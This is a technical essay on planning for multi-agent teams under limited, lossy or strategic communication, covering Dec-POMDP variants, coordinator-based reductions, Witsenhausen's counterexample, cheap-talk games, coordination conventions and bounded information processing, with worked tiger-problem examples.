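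A team that maximizes expected reward doesn't need the certainty that this result rules out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lone attack loses 1,000 points, a joint attack earns 10, and the enemy captures each messenger with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If the first general sends one messenger and attacks without waiting for a reply, the expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. If she sends three messengers with the same order, the chance that none gets through is 0.001, and the expected result rises to 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99. The generals still lack common knowledge, but their expected result is close to the 10 points they would get with a perfect channel.

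A simple bound covers other teams. Let V be the centralized value, V_min the lowest total reward the team could possibly collect, and q the probability that at least one message gets lost during the task. Assume that losses don't depend on what the agents observe. Each agent follows the single controller's plan as long as every message reaches it, and may do anything after a loss. The team's expected reward is then at least

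(1 − q)V + qV_min = V − q(V − V_min)

In the two-step tiger game, a pair that listens first scores −103 at worst. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a report, the team still gets at least 10.815 − 0.001 × 113.815, or about 10.70, on average. This lower bound is weaker for long tasks, because each extra message might be lost, and for tasks in which one mistake is disastrous. If the generals treat a lone attack as infinitely bad, the lower bound is minus infinity.

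The possibility of loss also makes it risky to save on messages by staying silent. In the example of the blocked road, B takes silence to mean that the road is open. If A's warning gets lost, A goes south while B goes north. A team with an unreliable channel may therefore do better to send regular reports, despite the extra messages, so that agents notice when one is missing.

### When the agents' own actions open the channel

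A rover behind a hill may have to climb it before it can send anything. Al-Husseini and colleagues argue that earlier models of penalized, delayed, noisy and intermittent communication leave this out, because the agents' actions in those models don't affect their later ability to communicate. Pynadath and Tambe's model is a partial exception, since the penalty for a message can depend on the state and agents can move to states where it is lower. An infinite penalty in some states would have much the same effect as preventing the agents from communicating there.

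The *semi-decentralized* POMDP, or SDec-POMDP, makes the channel an explicit part of the model. Each agent has a waiting time until it can next share information, and the probabilities of different waiting times depend on the state and the agents' actions. A step then works as follows:

- Agents whose waiting time is zero are connected. They put their histories on a shared blackboard, read what the others have put there, and carry out their parts of a joint action chosen from its contents.
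- Agents whose waiting time is above zero are cut off. They add their own actions and observations to their private histories and follow their own policies.

One part of a team can therefore act like an MPOMDP while another acts like a Dec-POMDP, and agents can move from one part to the other. In examples from Al-Husseini and colleagues, firefighters share their histories when they work on the same house, and robots pushing boxes share theirs when they both stand in marked squares. In another, an aircraft and a boat evacuating a patient can talk only when one has reached a pick-up or drop-off point and the other is right next to it. Planning for such a team includes deciding whether a detour to make contact is worthwhile. In a Dec-POMDP-Com, by contrast, agents can talk whenever they are willing to accept the penalty for doing so.

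In their version of the tiger game, two agents that both listen have a 75 per cent chance of sharing what they have heard. Over two steps, with the usual hearing accuracy of 0.85, I can be exact about the result:

−2 + 0.75 × 12.815 + 0.25 × (−2) = 7.11

The second step is worth 12.815 to agents that have pooled their hearings and −2 to agents that have not. This assumes that both agents know whether the exchange took place. Al-Husseini and colleagues assume instant, noise-free sharing among connected agents. Contact may fail, but connected agents can be sure that they have read the same thing on the blackboard, so the generals' problem does not arise.

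### What "equivalent" means in the semi-decentralized model

Al-Husseini and colleagues state that the SDec-POMDP is equivalent to both the MPOMDP and the Dec-POMDP. These claims can't both be true in the everyday sense of "equivalent", because the MPOMDP and the Dec-POMDP would then be equivalent to each other, and the two have different optimal values in the two-step tiger game and in the longer problems that Al-Husseini and colleagues solve.

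By their definition, two models are equivalent if each *reduces* to the other. One model reduces to another if any problem in the first can be rewritten as a problem in the second, possibly with more agents, states and observations. The reductions in the two directions do very different things.

The older models are special cases of the SDec-POMDP. An SDec-POMDP is an MPOMDP if every agent is connected at every step, and a Dec-POMDP if the blackboard stays empty and each agent receives only its own information. Rewriting either model as an SDec-POMDP preserves the environment and the value of every joint policy.

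To rewrite an SDec-POMDP as an MPOMDP, Al-Husseini and colleagues add an extra agent to serve as the blackboard, make the waiting times part of the state, and enlarge the observations to include whole histories. They then build a policy that imitates the original team, with connected agents following the blackboard and the others using only their private histories. This shows that a single controller can copy anything the semi-decentralized team does. The controller can also get a higher reward than the team by using what the cut-off agents observe. The proof that the values match covers only the case in which all agents are always connected, so it doesn't show that the two models have the same optimum when contact is intermittent.

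The reduction to a Dec-POMDP can keep the limits on what each agent knows, because the enlarged observations can deliver shared histories only to connected agents. But the rewritten problem may be exponentially larger than the original, because there are exponentially many possible histories. Al-Husseini and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that planning for an SDec-POMDP is NEXP-complete. The reduction can't establish this by itself because of that growth, but a direct argument can, at least for tasks with a limited number of steps. The problem is at least as hard as planning for teams that can't communicate, since those teams are a special case. It is also in NEXP, because a nondeterministic algorithm can guess an exponentially long joint policy and check it in exponential time.

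Their proofs for delayed sharing and for the Dec-POMDP-Com also rely on the Dec-POMDP. The delayed-sharing proof appears to contain a slip, because it sets the delay k to zero and then refers to the construction for silent teams. Under their definition, a delay of zero means that everyone shares everything immediately, and silence requires a delay at least as long as the task.

For any one environment, the three models therefore give an ordering of values:

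silent team ≤ semi-decentralized team ≤ single controller

A semi-decentralized team can do at least as well as a silent team because it can imitate one, and a central controller can do at least as well as either because it can imitate both. In the two-step tiger game, the best value is −4 for the silent team, 7.11 for the semi-decentralized team and 10.815 for the controller.

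## Proofs that a team with little or no communication can still be planned as one agent

A team without free communication usually performs worse than a single controller, but its designer can still treat the planning as a problem for one agent. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) proved this for a broad family of teams in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. Their proof uses an imaginary *coordinator* who knows only the information that all team members share.

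### Rules in place of actions

The coordinator gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. It gives a rule rather than a specific action because the best action may depend on something only the agent has seen. In the tiger game, "open the right-hand door if you heard the tiger on the left, and otherwise listen" is a prescription.

In Nayyar and colleagues' simplest example, two agents each make one decision after seeing a common signal and their own private signal. Every signal and action has two possible values. An agent's strategy gives an action for each of the four combinations of common and private signal, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies per agent and 256 pairs. The coordinator sees the common signal before it chooses, so its rule for each agent only has to give an action for each of the two values of that agent's private signal.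 That leaves 2² = 4 rules per agent and 16 pairs. The coordinator searches the 16 pairs for each value of the common signal, or 32 in all, and finds a plan as good as the best of the 256.

Their general model covers tasks with many steps. Each agent has its current observation, a local memory and access to a shared memory. A fixed protocol determines what each agent adds to the shared memory after it acts. Agents may share everything after a delay, share at regular intervals, share their actions but not their observations, or share nothing. The tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) notes that researchers had already used versions of the idea for several of these cases.

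### Why the coordinator faces a POMDP

The proof matches each part of the coordinator's problem with a part of a single-agent POMDP:

| In a POMDP | In the coordinator's problem |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | The state of the world, together with every agent's current observation and local memory |
| Action | One prescription for each agent |
| Observation | Whatever the agents have just added to the shared memory |
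| Reward | The team's reward |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The hidden state includes everything the agents know privately, so the hidden state and the prescriptions together determine what every agent does.
2. The agents' actions and the present state of the world fix the probabilities of what happens next, including what each agent observes, remembers and shares. Earlier events make no further difference.
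3. The expected reward at each step also depends only on the hidden state and the prescriptions. The coordinator therefore faces a POMDP.
4. In a POMDP, a belief about the hidden state is all that the decision-maker needs. The coordinator can keep a belief Π, conditioned on the shared memory and its own past prescriptions, and choose new prescriptions from that.
5. Any joint policy for the real team gives the coordinator a plan with the same reward: it reads the shared memory and hands each agent the part of its policy that applies. In the other direction, each agent knows everything the coordinator knows, so it can work out its own prescription and follow it.

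Because of the fifth step, the team needs no actual coordinator. The agents only have to agree on the coordinator's plan before they start, and nobody has to send prescriptions during the task.

There is therefore a best plan in which agent i acts according to

action = g(current observation, local memory, Π)

The belief Π replaces the part of the history that all the agents share. The private part stays as it was.

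### Counting prescriptions in the tiger problem

If the tiger agents pool everything they hear, neither has any private information when it acts. A prescription is then just an action, and the coordinator chooses among 3 × 3 = 9 joint actions at every step.

If they share nothing, the number of prescriptions grows with the number of things each agent might have heard. The following counts are for agents that have listened at every earlier step:

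| Step | Possible private histories per agent | Prescriptions per agent | Joint prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3² = 9 | 81 |
| 3 | 4 | 3⁴ = 81 | 6,561 |
| 4 | 8 | 3⁸ = 6,561 | 43,046,721 |

The three-step game has 4.8 million joint policies, the product of the first three entries in the last column. With a one-step delay, each agent's only private information is the latest noise it heard, so the coordinator chooses among 81 joint prescriptions at every step after the first.

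Sharing makes each choice smaller even though it gives the team more possible plans. At the second step of the tiger game, the figures are:

| What both agents know | Complete second-step plans | Joint prescriptions in each case | Cases | Prescriptions to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hearing | 81 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| One agent's hearing | 729 | 27 | 2 | 54 |
| Both hearings | 6,561 | 9 | 4 | 36 |

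Nayyar and colleagues contrast their method with an older one, the designer's approach, in which a planner chooses complete rules in advance, so the second column applies. The coordinator sees the common information first and chooses only the part of each rule that applies to it. This advantage disappears when the agents share no information.

Planning for silent teams is NEXP-hard in general, and rewriting the problem as a single-agent one doesn't remove that difficulty. The single-agent problem is much larger than the original because its hidden state includes every agent's private history, and the number of prescriptions grows even faster than the number of hidden states.

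### One optimizer in planning, but not in behaviour

For the silent tiger pair, the coordinator observes nothing, so it can choose every prescription before the game begins. The pair can therefore be planned as one optimizer, but it doesn't behave like one, because its value of −4 is below the centralized value.

More bandwidth would raise the best reward the pair could attain and make the coordinator's choices smaller, but a single process could choose the joint policy with or without the extra bandwidth. The proof shows only that joint planning is possible, though, and a given team's policies may have arisen in some other way.

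Planning for one agent at a time can produce a worse result than planning for all of them jointly. In the *person-by-person* approach, a planner improves one agent's strategy while holding the others fixed, then moves on to the next agent, until no single change helps. Suppose both tiger agents listen at the first step and then open the left-hand door whatever they heard. The second step has an expected reward of −15. An agent that heard the tiger on the left expects to find it behind that door, but opening the door with its partner still gives the highest expected reward, −39.5, compared with −84.5 for listening and −100 for opening the other door. An agent that heard the tiger on the right also does best to open the left-hand door. Neither agent can improve the plan alone, but if both listened at the second step instead, the team would get −2. A coordinator would find that switch because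 it compares joint prescriptions.

### Three kinds of information structure

The coordinator's belief can depend on the prescriptions it has given. Suppose the tiger agents can see each other's actions but can't report what they hear. One agent has the prescription "open the right-hand door if you heard the tiger on the left, and otherwise listen". If it listens, its partner can infer that it heard the tiger on the right. If its prescription had been "always listen", its partner would have learned nothing from the same action. Conveying private information through an action is called *signalling*.

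Control theorists classify information structures by whether agents know what lay behind the actions that affect them. They treat each agent at each step as a separate decision-maker:

- In a **classical** structure, each decision-maker knows everything that earlier ones knew. A single controller with perfect memory has this structure, and so does a team that shares every observation at once.
- In a **quasi-classical** or *partially nested* structure, a decision-maker needs to know only what was known to those whose actions can affect its information, directly or indirectly. The structure is *strictly* quasi-classical if it also knows their actions.
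- In a **non-classical** structure, someone's action can affect what a later decision-maker learns, but the later one doesn't know everything on which the first one acted.

The silent tiger game is non-classical once it has three steps. An agent may open a door at the second step because of what it heard at the first. This moves the tiger and makes the next noise its partner hears meaningless, but the partner doesn't know what the agent heard. If the agents share everything with a one-step delay, the partner knows by the third step what the agent heard at the first, and the game becomes strictly quasi-classical.

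These classes matter most in problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. In such a problem, the best rule for a single controller is linear, meaning that it multiplies what the controller observes by fixed numbers. Ho and Chu proved in 1972 that teams with partially nested information also have an optimal linear rule, possibly with an added constant. Hans Witsenhausen had shown in 1968 that the best rule for a non-classical team may be nonlinear.

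### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Two controllers try to bring a number close to zero. The first sees the starting value exactly but has to pay to change it. The second can change it for nothing but sees it only through noise. In the notation of Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*:

- The starting value X₀ is Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
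- The first controller sees X₀ and adds U₁, which gives X₁ = X₀ + U₁.
- The second controller sees Y = X₁ + N, where N is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The second controller subtracts U₂, which leaves X₂ = X₁ − U₂.

The team wants to minimize

J = k² E[U₁²] + E[(X₁ − U₂)²]

where E means the average and k sets the price of the first controller's effort. The structure is non-classical because the first controller's action changes what the second one sees, but the second doesn't know X₀.

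Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, work through the standard case, where σ = 5 and k = 0.2. In each row here, the second controller makes a good guess at X₁ from what it sees:

| What the first controller does | Cost of its effort | Remaining error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Cancels X₀ completely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
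| Shrinks X₀ by about 4 per cent, a best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Moves a positive X₀ to +4 and a negative X₀ to −4 | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |

The nonlinear rule in the last row has less than half the cost of any linear rule. The second controller knows that X₁ is either +4 or −4, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 rarely makes one look like the other, so it can nearly always identify X₁ and cancel it. The first controller's action both regulates the number and signals its value to the second controller. Zhu and Başar reduce the cost to about 0.3648 by using a better spacing than 4.

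Pynadath and Tambe's model kept messages separate from actions that affect the world. Here the first controller can send a message only by changing the world, and that change adds to the team's cost. If the second controller also had the first one's information, the first could do nothing, the second could subtract X₀, and the cost would be zero, which is lower than the signalling team can achieve.

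A perfect channel would therefore remove the problem, but Grover and Sahai argue in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) that the problem's core difficulty can remain when the controllers have an external channel. They also found that in versions with bounded noise and with an adversary, rules that round the state to a few levels can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

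A coordinator could plan for this team too, at least if the numbers are rounded to finitely many values. The controllers have no common observations, so the coordinator chooses a function for the first controller and then one for the second. The second function is easy to choose because the best guess at X₁ is its average value given Y, but the first is hard. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in the 1980s that a discrete version of the problem is NP-complete, and nobody has found a formula for the best first function in the standard case.

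Signalling isn't always worthwhile. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, found numerically that linear rules are best for some values of the parameters and nonlinear rules for others. In their preprint, Lu and Li claim to have proved exactly where the boundary lies. If σ is at most ½, a linear rule is always best. Otherwise it is best only when k is at least

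(2 − q)√(1 − q²), where q lies between 0 and 1 and σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1

For σ = 5, this threshold is about 1.98, far above the standard case's 0.2. A numerical search at 192 pairs of parameters found a rule that beat the best linear one in 39 cases, all on the side of the boundary where the theorem predicts it. A search can miss improvements, so this supports the result but does not confirm it.

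Longer chains add more ways to settle on a plan that isn't the best one. Zhu and Başar added a third controller, so the middle one has to read a signal and send another with the same action. Even with linear signalling rules, they found three plans that no small adjustment could improve. In one, the first controller does nearly all the work; in another, the first two do almost nothing; in the third, they divide the work. Which plan is best changes abruptly as the starting variance grows.

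### Communication rules that keep planning tractable

An agent that can choose when to send messages can also signal through that choice. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, study when a planner can handle such choices efficiently. Their agents share some information automatically and can share more by accepting a penalty. At each step, the agents observe, share with the whole team, and then act.

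Liu and colleagues assume throughout that the team's pooled observations are informative: two different beliefs about the state must predict observations that differ by at least some fixed proportion, γ. This rules out some of the hardest single-agent problems. They then show that planning can still be intractable in four situations:

| What goes wrong | Difficulty of planning |
|---|---|
| The automatic sharing leaves a non-classical structure | PSPACE-hard, even for a nearly optimal plan |
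| Agents decide what to send on the basis of private information | NP-hard |
| Agents can remember or share actions that have no effect on the state | NP-hard |
| The other agents' observations can't register every difference in the state | PSPACE-hard, even for a nearly optimal plan |

An optional communication channel doesn't solve the first problem, because sending messages may hurt the team more than it helps. In the third problem, an action with no effect of its own becomes a signal once other agents learn of it.

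To avoid the second problem, Liu and colleagues require agents to decide what to share using only common information. Agents may still send private observations, but what they observed can't affect whether they send it. For example, the rule "report your second hearing if our first hearings disagreed" is allowed, but "speak only if you heard the tiger on the left" is not.

This restriction can reduce the team's reward. In the two-step tiger game, an agent can no longer halve the average cost of reporting by letting silence stand for one of the two noises, so it pays the full price c for every report:

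| Price c | Best reward if the choice to speak may depend on what the agent heard | Best reward under the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1.5 | −4 |

At a price of 12, the restricted pair does best to stay silent.

In return, planning becomes much easier. Liu and colleagues prove that if automatic sharing gives a quasi-classical structure and the team avoids the other three problems, the structure stays quasi-classical when agents send extra messages. They split each step into one for communicating and one for acting, and add to the common information any past actions that affected the state and that the agents could already work out. The coordinator's belief then depends only on the common information, whatever strategies the agents used to reach it, so a planner doesn't have to consider every possible past strategy. The planner can translate the solution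 back into rules for the original team without losing reward.

For eight patterns of automatic sharing, including a one-step delay, this gives a nearly optimal plan in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Choosing prescriptions for even a single step is NP-hard in general, so most of the patterns need further conditions, such as a reward that is a sum of separate terms for each agent. The exception is a pair in which one agent shares immediately and the other shares one step late.

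Liu and colleagues also ran their algorithms on two benchmarks in which agents automatically shared information after a one-step delay. Their guarantee does not cover the tiger game, because the sound heard after a door opens reveals nothing about the tiger, which makes γ zero. The results still followed the expected order. In the ten-step game, with each step's reward rescaled to between 0 and 1, the agents scored 3.31 without extra messages and 3.87 when they shared everything without penalty. When messages carried a penalty, the agents' net scores rose from 3.37 at the highest penalty to 3.69 at the lowest.

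On the other benchmark, a three-by-three grid, agents that shared everything without penalty scored 0.15 over ten steps, compared with 0.73 for agents with the one-step delay. Extra information can't make the best possible plan worse, so the algorithm must have failed to find a good plan.

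## What free communication does not supply: common goals, an agreed plan and computing power

Agents with a perfect communication channel may still fail to act as one. Free messages let them match a single controller only if they want the same thing, settle on the same plan and can work out what their pooled information implies, none of which the channel provides. A team may also have a single planner even when its members can hardly communicate.

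### An adviser with slightly different aims

Economists call messages *cheap talk* if they cost nothing to send and commit nobody to anything. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed sender will tell a receiver whose preferences differ a little from its own. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, use the standard version of the model:

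- The sender sees a state θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.
- The sender sends any message it likes.
- The receiver, who cannot see θ, chooses a number y.
- The receiver's payoff is −(y − θ)², and the sender's is −(y − θ − b)².

The receiver wants y to equal θ, while the sender wants y to be higher than θ by b, the preference gap. In an example from *Signaling Games* (2007), θ is the right amount to spend on a public project, and the sender always wants to spend a bit more.

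The sender could report θ to any number of decimal places, but honest reporting is not stable. Suppose b is 0.1 and the receiver believes every report. A sender that sees 0.4 will then report 0.5. A receiver that expects this will subtract 0.1, so the sender will report 0.6, and so on. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains θ.

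The preference gap limits the number of intervals. The receiver responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of the interval it names. If θ lies exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise senders with states just beside the boundary would switch. The sender's ideal point, θ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length ℓ and there are N of them, then

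Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

Since ℓ has to be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest number of distinguishable messages is therefore

N* = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The last two columns here give the receiver's average squared error:

| Gap b | Messages | Intervals | Error when the receiver decides | Error when the sender decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
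| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

With a gap of 0.25 between the agents' goals, there is only one message, so it conveys nothing. Even a gap of 0.001 allows only 22 messages. Two agents with the same goal and a vocabulary of three words would divide the range into equal thirds, for an error of about 0.009, which is lower than that of a pair with a perfect channel and a gap of 0.05.

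Both sides lose from this vagueness. If the sender could bind itself to tell the truth, the receiver's error would be zero and the sender would lose only b², less than in any of these equilibria. In all three rows, the receiver would also do better by letting the sender choose y than by asking it for a report. Firms face a similar choice between central and local decision-making. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek compare the two in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, where managers have private information and report it strategically.

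Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof. More importantly, the formula covers only a single message. Chen and colleagues credit Krishna and Morgan with showing that a two-round conversation can convey some information for gaps up to 1/√8, or about 0.35. The sender reveals a little, and then a lottery that neither side controls determines whether it may reveal more. At a gap of ½ or above, even a neutral mediator can't help.

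### When a worse channel is better

An unreliable channel can never raise the best reward a team could get, because agents with a reliable one could imitate it by ignoring some of their messages. This argument fails if the agents have different goals. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe an example by Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time makes communication possible. My version has invented numbers. An adviser knows whether a project is strong or weak, which are equally likely, and a manager decides what to do with it. Each cell gives the adviser's payoff and then the manager's:

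| | Expand | Continue | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong project | 10, 10 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Weak project | 5, 0 | 8, 6 | 0, 8 |

If messages always arrive, the manager closes the project when the adviser admits that it is weak, so the adviser claims that it is strong. The manager learns nothing and continues the project. On average, the adviser gets 4 and the manager 6.

Now suppose the adviser sends the pigeon only when the project is strong. If the pigeon arrives, the manager expands the project. If it doesn't, the project may be weak or the pigeon may be lost. The probability of a strong project is then one third, so the manager does best to continue. An adviser with a weak project gets 8 by staying silent and would average 6.5 by sending the pigeon, so it has no reason to lie. The averages rise to 6.5 for the adviser and 7 for the manager. With a reliable channel, the manager could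 promise to ignore half the messages but would have no reason to keep the promise.

Blume and colleagues prove that adding a little noise can also improve the outcome for almost every preference gap in the model with uniform states and quadratic losses.

### Which of two equally good plans?

A common goal gives a sender a reason to tell the truth, but it does not guarantee useful communication. *Signaling Games* points out that every cheap-talk game with an equilibrium has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to what the sender saw and the receiver ignores them. This holds even if the two have identical interests. Neither can fix this alone, because the sender gains nothing by telling the truth to a receiver who ignores it, and the receiver gains nothing by listening to uninformative messages. The agents need a common language before they can benefit from the channel.

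They may also need more than a language. Take the corridor from the tiger problem, remove the tiger and put treasure behind both doors. Both agents know this. They still gain 20 if they open the same door and lose 100 if they open different ones:

| | B opens left | B opens right |
|---|---|---|
| A opens left | 20 | −100 |
| A opens right | −100 | 20 |

A single controller can pick either door for both agents and collect 20. Two separate agents will each work out that "both left" and "both right" are the best joint actions, but this doesn't tell them which one to choose. If each picks at random, they open different doors half the time and average −40. They would do better to listen, which scores −2. They have the same goal and the same information, so they have no more facts to report to each other.

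Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, examines how far single-agent planning methods carry over to groups. One reason they need an addition is that a policy assigning a best joint action to each state is a complete plan for one controller, but for several agents it is complete only if they all have the same policy.

A convention such as "if in doubt, go left" would solve the problem. The designer can supply it, or the agents can repeat whatever worked last time. A more general convention is to rank the agents and each agent's actions. Among the best joint actions, everyone keeps those in which the first agent's action ranks highest, then breaks any remaining ties by the second agent's ranking, and so on. This works for ties that nobody foresaw, but the names of the agents and actions have to mean the same thing to everyone. For example, two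 robots facing each other across a corridor would disagree about which door is on the left.

The agents can also announce their actions. "I am opening the left-hand door" gives the receiver no information about the world, but here it raises the reward from −2 to 20. Such announcements were redundant for agents that already knew the joint policy, but these agents don't know it. If both announce a door at the same moment, as Pynadath and Tambe's model allows, the announcements may conflict. The agents then need a rule about whose choice counts, or they could keep announcing doors at random until they name the same one. The probability that they still disagree after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Either way, both agents must already be following the same procedure.

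Making the agents identical is not a general solution. Two copies of one program that break ties in the same way will open the same door here, but if they meet at a doorway wide enough for only one, they will both wait or both go.

The risk of a clash affects earlier decisions too, because a situation with a large reward may be worth little to agents that can't coordinate in it. Boutilier, in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, deals with this by adding the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the world. Suppose the game with two treasures repeats for T steps, and the agents can see each other's choices but can't exchange messages. They pick doors at random until they match and then stay with that door. Their expected total is

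20T − 120(1 − 2⁻ᵀ)

Listening throughout would give −2T, so this method is better only if the game lasts at least six steps. The calculation requires an extra state variable that a single controller does not need, which records whether the agents have matched yet.

### Free messages still take time to process

Even if the agents have the same goal and all the conventions they need, under full reporting each agent still has to turn everyone's observations into an action. If ten agents each send a 1,000-word report at every step, each must read 9,000 words and then repeat the whole calculation that a single controller would make, so the work is not divided among them.

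Roy Radner, who had developed the theory of teams with Marschak, later studied organizations in which processing is the main constraint. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) represents managers as processors of limited capacity and measures an organization's efficiency by the number of processors and the delay between receiving information and carrying out a decision.

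Adding up a column of figures illustrates the problem. Suppose that one processor can add two numbers in one step, and that processors can send each other their results instantly and for nothing. To add 1,024 numbers, they need:

| Processors | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 32 | 36 |
| 128 | 14 |
| 512 or more | 10 |

With 32 processors, adding 1,024 numbers takes 36 steps. Each processor adds 32 numbers in 31 steps, and combining the 32 subtotals in pairs takes five more. More processors cannot reduce the total below ten steps, because each step can at best halve how many numbers remain. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) gives the general rule that the time for operations of this type grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items, however many managers share the task.

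Van Zandt and Radner argue that firms hire administrators because no one person could process all the information alone. The cost of sending messages can't explain the hiring, since new administrators often arrive with no private information about the firm and only add to the communication it needs. Radner (1996) remarks in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm* that sending and receiving memos is much easier and cheaper than processing them. He concludes that in a large organization only a small fraction of the available information can influence any one decision, and that different people have to make decisions using different information.

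This undoes part of what free communication achieved. In the proof, all the agents act on the same history. If they can't process all of it in time, each has to act on the part it has read, and the agents again know different things.

Dividing the work isn't always best, even if extra managers cost nothing, because a manager can't read newer data while reading a subordinate's summary. Van Zandt and Radner construct a case in which a summary is always less valuable than a fresh observation, so a single manager should make each decision alone. They compare this to a time when the world is changing quickly and it is better to read today's newspaper than to listen to a summary of the previous five days' news.

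Limited computing power also makes the single controller a less definite standard. The centralized value is what the controller could achieve if it could find and follow the best plan, however long the calculation takes. A controller with only one member's computing power may do worse than the team. For example, 128 processors can add 1,024 numbers within 20 steps, but a single processor cannot.

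Adding processors doesn't remove every limit. Radner distinguishes computation that is merely costly from what he calls truly bounded rationality, such as not knowing all the implications of what one knows. Two agents with this limitation may read the same history and reach different conclusions. The organization's designer has the same difficulty, and Radner recalls that some simple problems in the theory of teams soon became intractable for the designer. He mentions this when asking why research on teams had progressed so slowly since the 1970s.

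### Can anyone tell such a team from a single agent?

Someone who regards a freely communicating team as one optimizer can accept all these conditions and add them to the claim. If the agents have a common reward, a shared convention and enough computing power, then whatever they observe, they choose the joint action that a single controller with the same plan would choose. An observer who saw all the team's observations and actions, but not its internal messages, could not tell the team from the controller. The team would go around an obstacle if the controller would, and anyone who wanted to predict the team or bargain with it could treat it as one agent.

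A team can have separate parts that exchange messages and still count as one optimizer. If internal messages ruled the team out, they would also rule out a parallel computer. Radner makes a similar comparison, likening adding people to an organization to replacing a serial computer with a parallel one.

I think this argument is right about behaviour, but it doesn't show what the members want. The proof assumes a shared goal, and we can't tell from the team's behaviour whether its members have one. The agent on a fixed wage in the tiger game behaved just like one that wanted the treasure, and an agent that cares only about following the convention could too.

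We could tell these agents apart only by changing something that the comparison with the controller holds fixed. If the wage stops, the paid agent may leave. If someone replaces the convention with a worse one, the rule-follower will obey it, while the treasure-seeker has a reason to refuse. As long as the wage and the convention stay in place, the team's success does not show which kind of members it has.

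Whether a team can pursue a subgoal that none of its members represents depends on how "pursue" and "represent" are defined. Here, a team *pursues* a subgoal if it adjusts its actions to circumstances in ways that tend to bring the subgoal about. A member *represents* a subgoal if it has an internal record of the subgoal and uses that record in choosing what to do.

In a long tiger game, two agents that pool what they hear will keep listening while the evidence is balanced and open a door once it is strong enough. Finding the tiger is a subgoal, useful only because it leads to the treasure. Suppose each agent has its half of the plan as a table that lists an action for each history. One entry might pair "two noises from the left and two from the right" with "listen". Neither table contains any reference to finding the tiger, so neither agent represents the subgoal that the pair pursues. The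 computer that produced the tables may not have represented it either, if it only compared the total rewards of different joint policies.

By these definitions, a team can pursue a subgoal that no member represents. A single controller that acts from a table can also pursue a subgoal it doesn't represent, so the example alone doesn't show anything specific to teams. But a team can also divide its plan among its members. If every agent works out the whole joint plan from the pooled history, each has everything it needs to see what a given step is for. If the agents divide the work, as Radner's managers do, one may decide when to collect data while another decides how to use them, and neither has the whole plan. Someone who examined the members one at a time could then miss a subgoal that would be obvious from their joint policy.

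## Exactly solved problems: what communication is worth

If a problem is small enough, a computer can find the best joint policy for a silent team and for a team that talks. The difference between their rewards is the value of communication in that problem. Al-Husseini and colleagues studied two-agent problems, including four standard benchmarks and a medical evacuation problem they designed. They solved each one for a silent team, for a team that can share histories only in certain situations, and for a team that pools everything at every step.

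Exact solvers cannot try every plan. Box-pushing, one of the benchmarks, has about 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ joint policies over four steps. Solvers instead build plans one piece at a time and give each unfinished plan a score at least as high as any reward it could lead to. The pooled team's value can serve as this score for a silent team. The solver always extends the plan with the highest score, and when that plan is a finished one, no other plan can beat it. Solvers also merge equivalent histories. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that heard "left, right" is in the same position as one that heard "right, left".

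The sharing rules differ from problem to problem:

| Problem | Task | When the agents can share their histories |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Find the treasure door | With a 75 per cent chance whenever both listen |
| Fire-fighting | Put out fires in a row of three houses, losing points at each step for every fire still burning | When both work on the same house |
| Box-pushing | Push a small box to the goal for 10 points, or a large one, which takes both robots, for 100 | When both stand in marked squares |
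| Medical evacuation | Bring an aircraft and a boat together to load a patient, and again to unload at a hospital | When one craft has arrived and the other is one square short (at the patient's site, only if the aircraft arrives first) |

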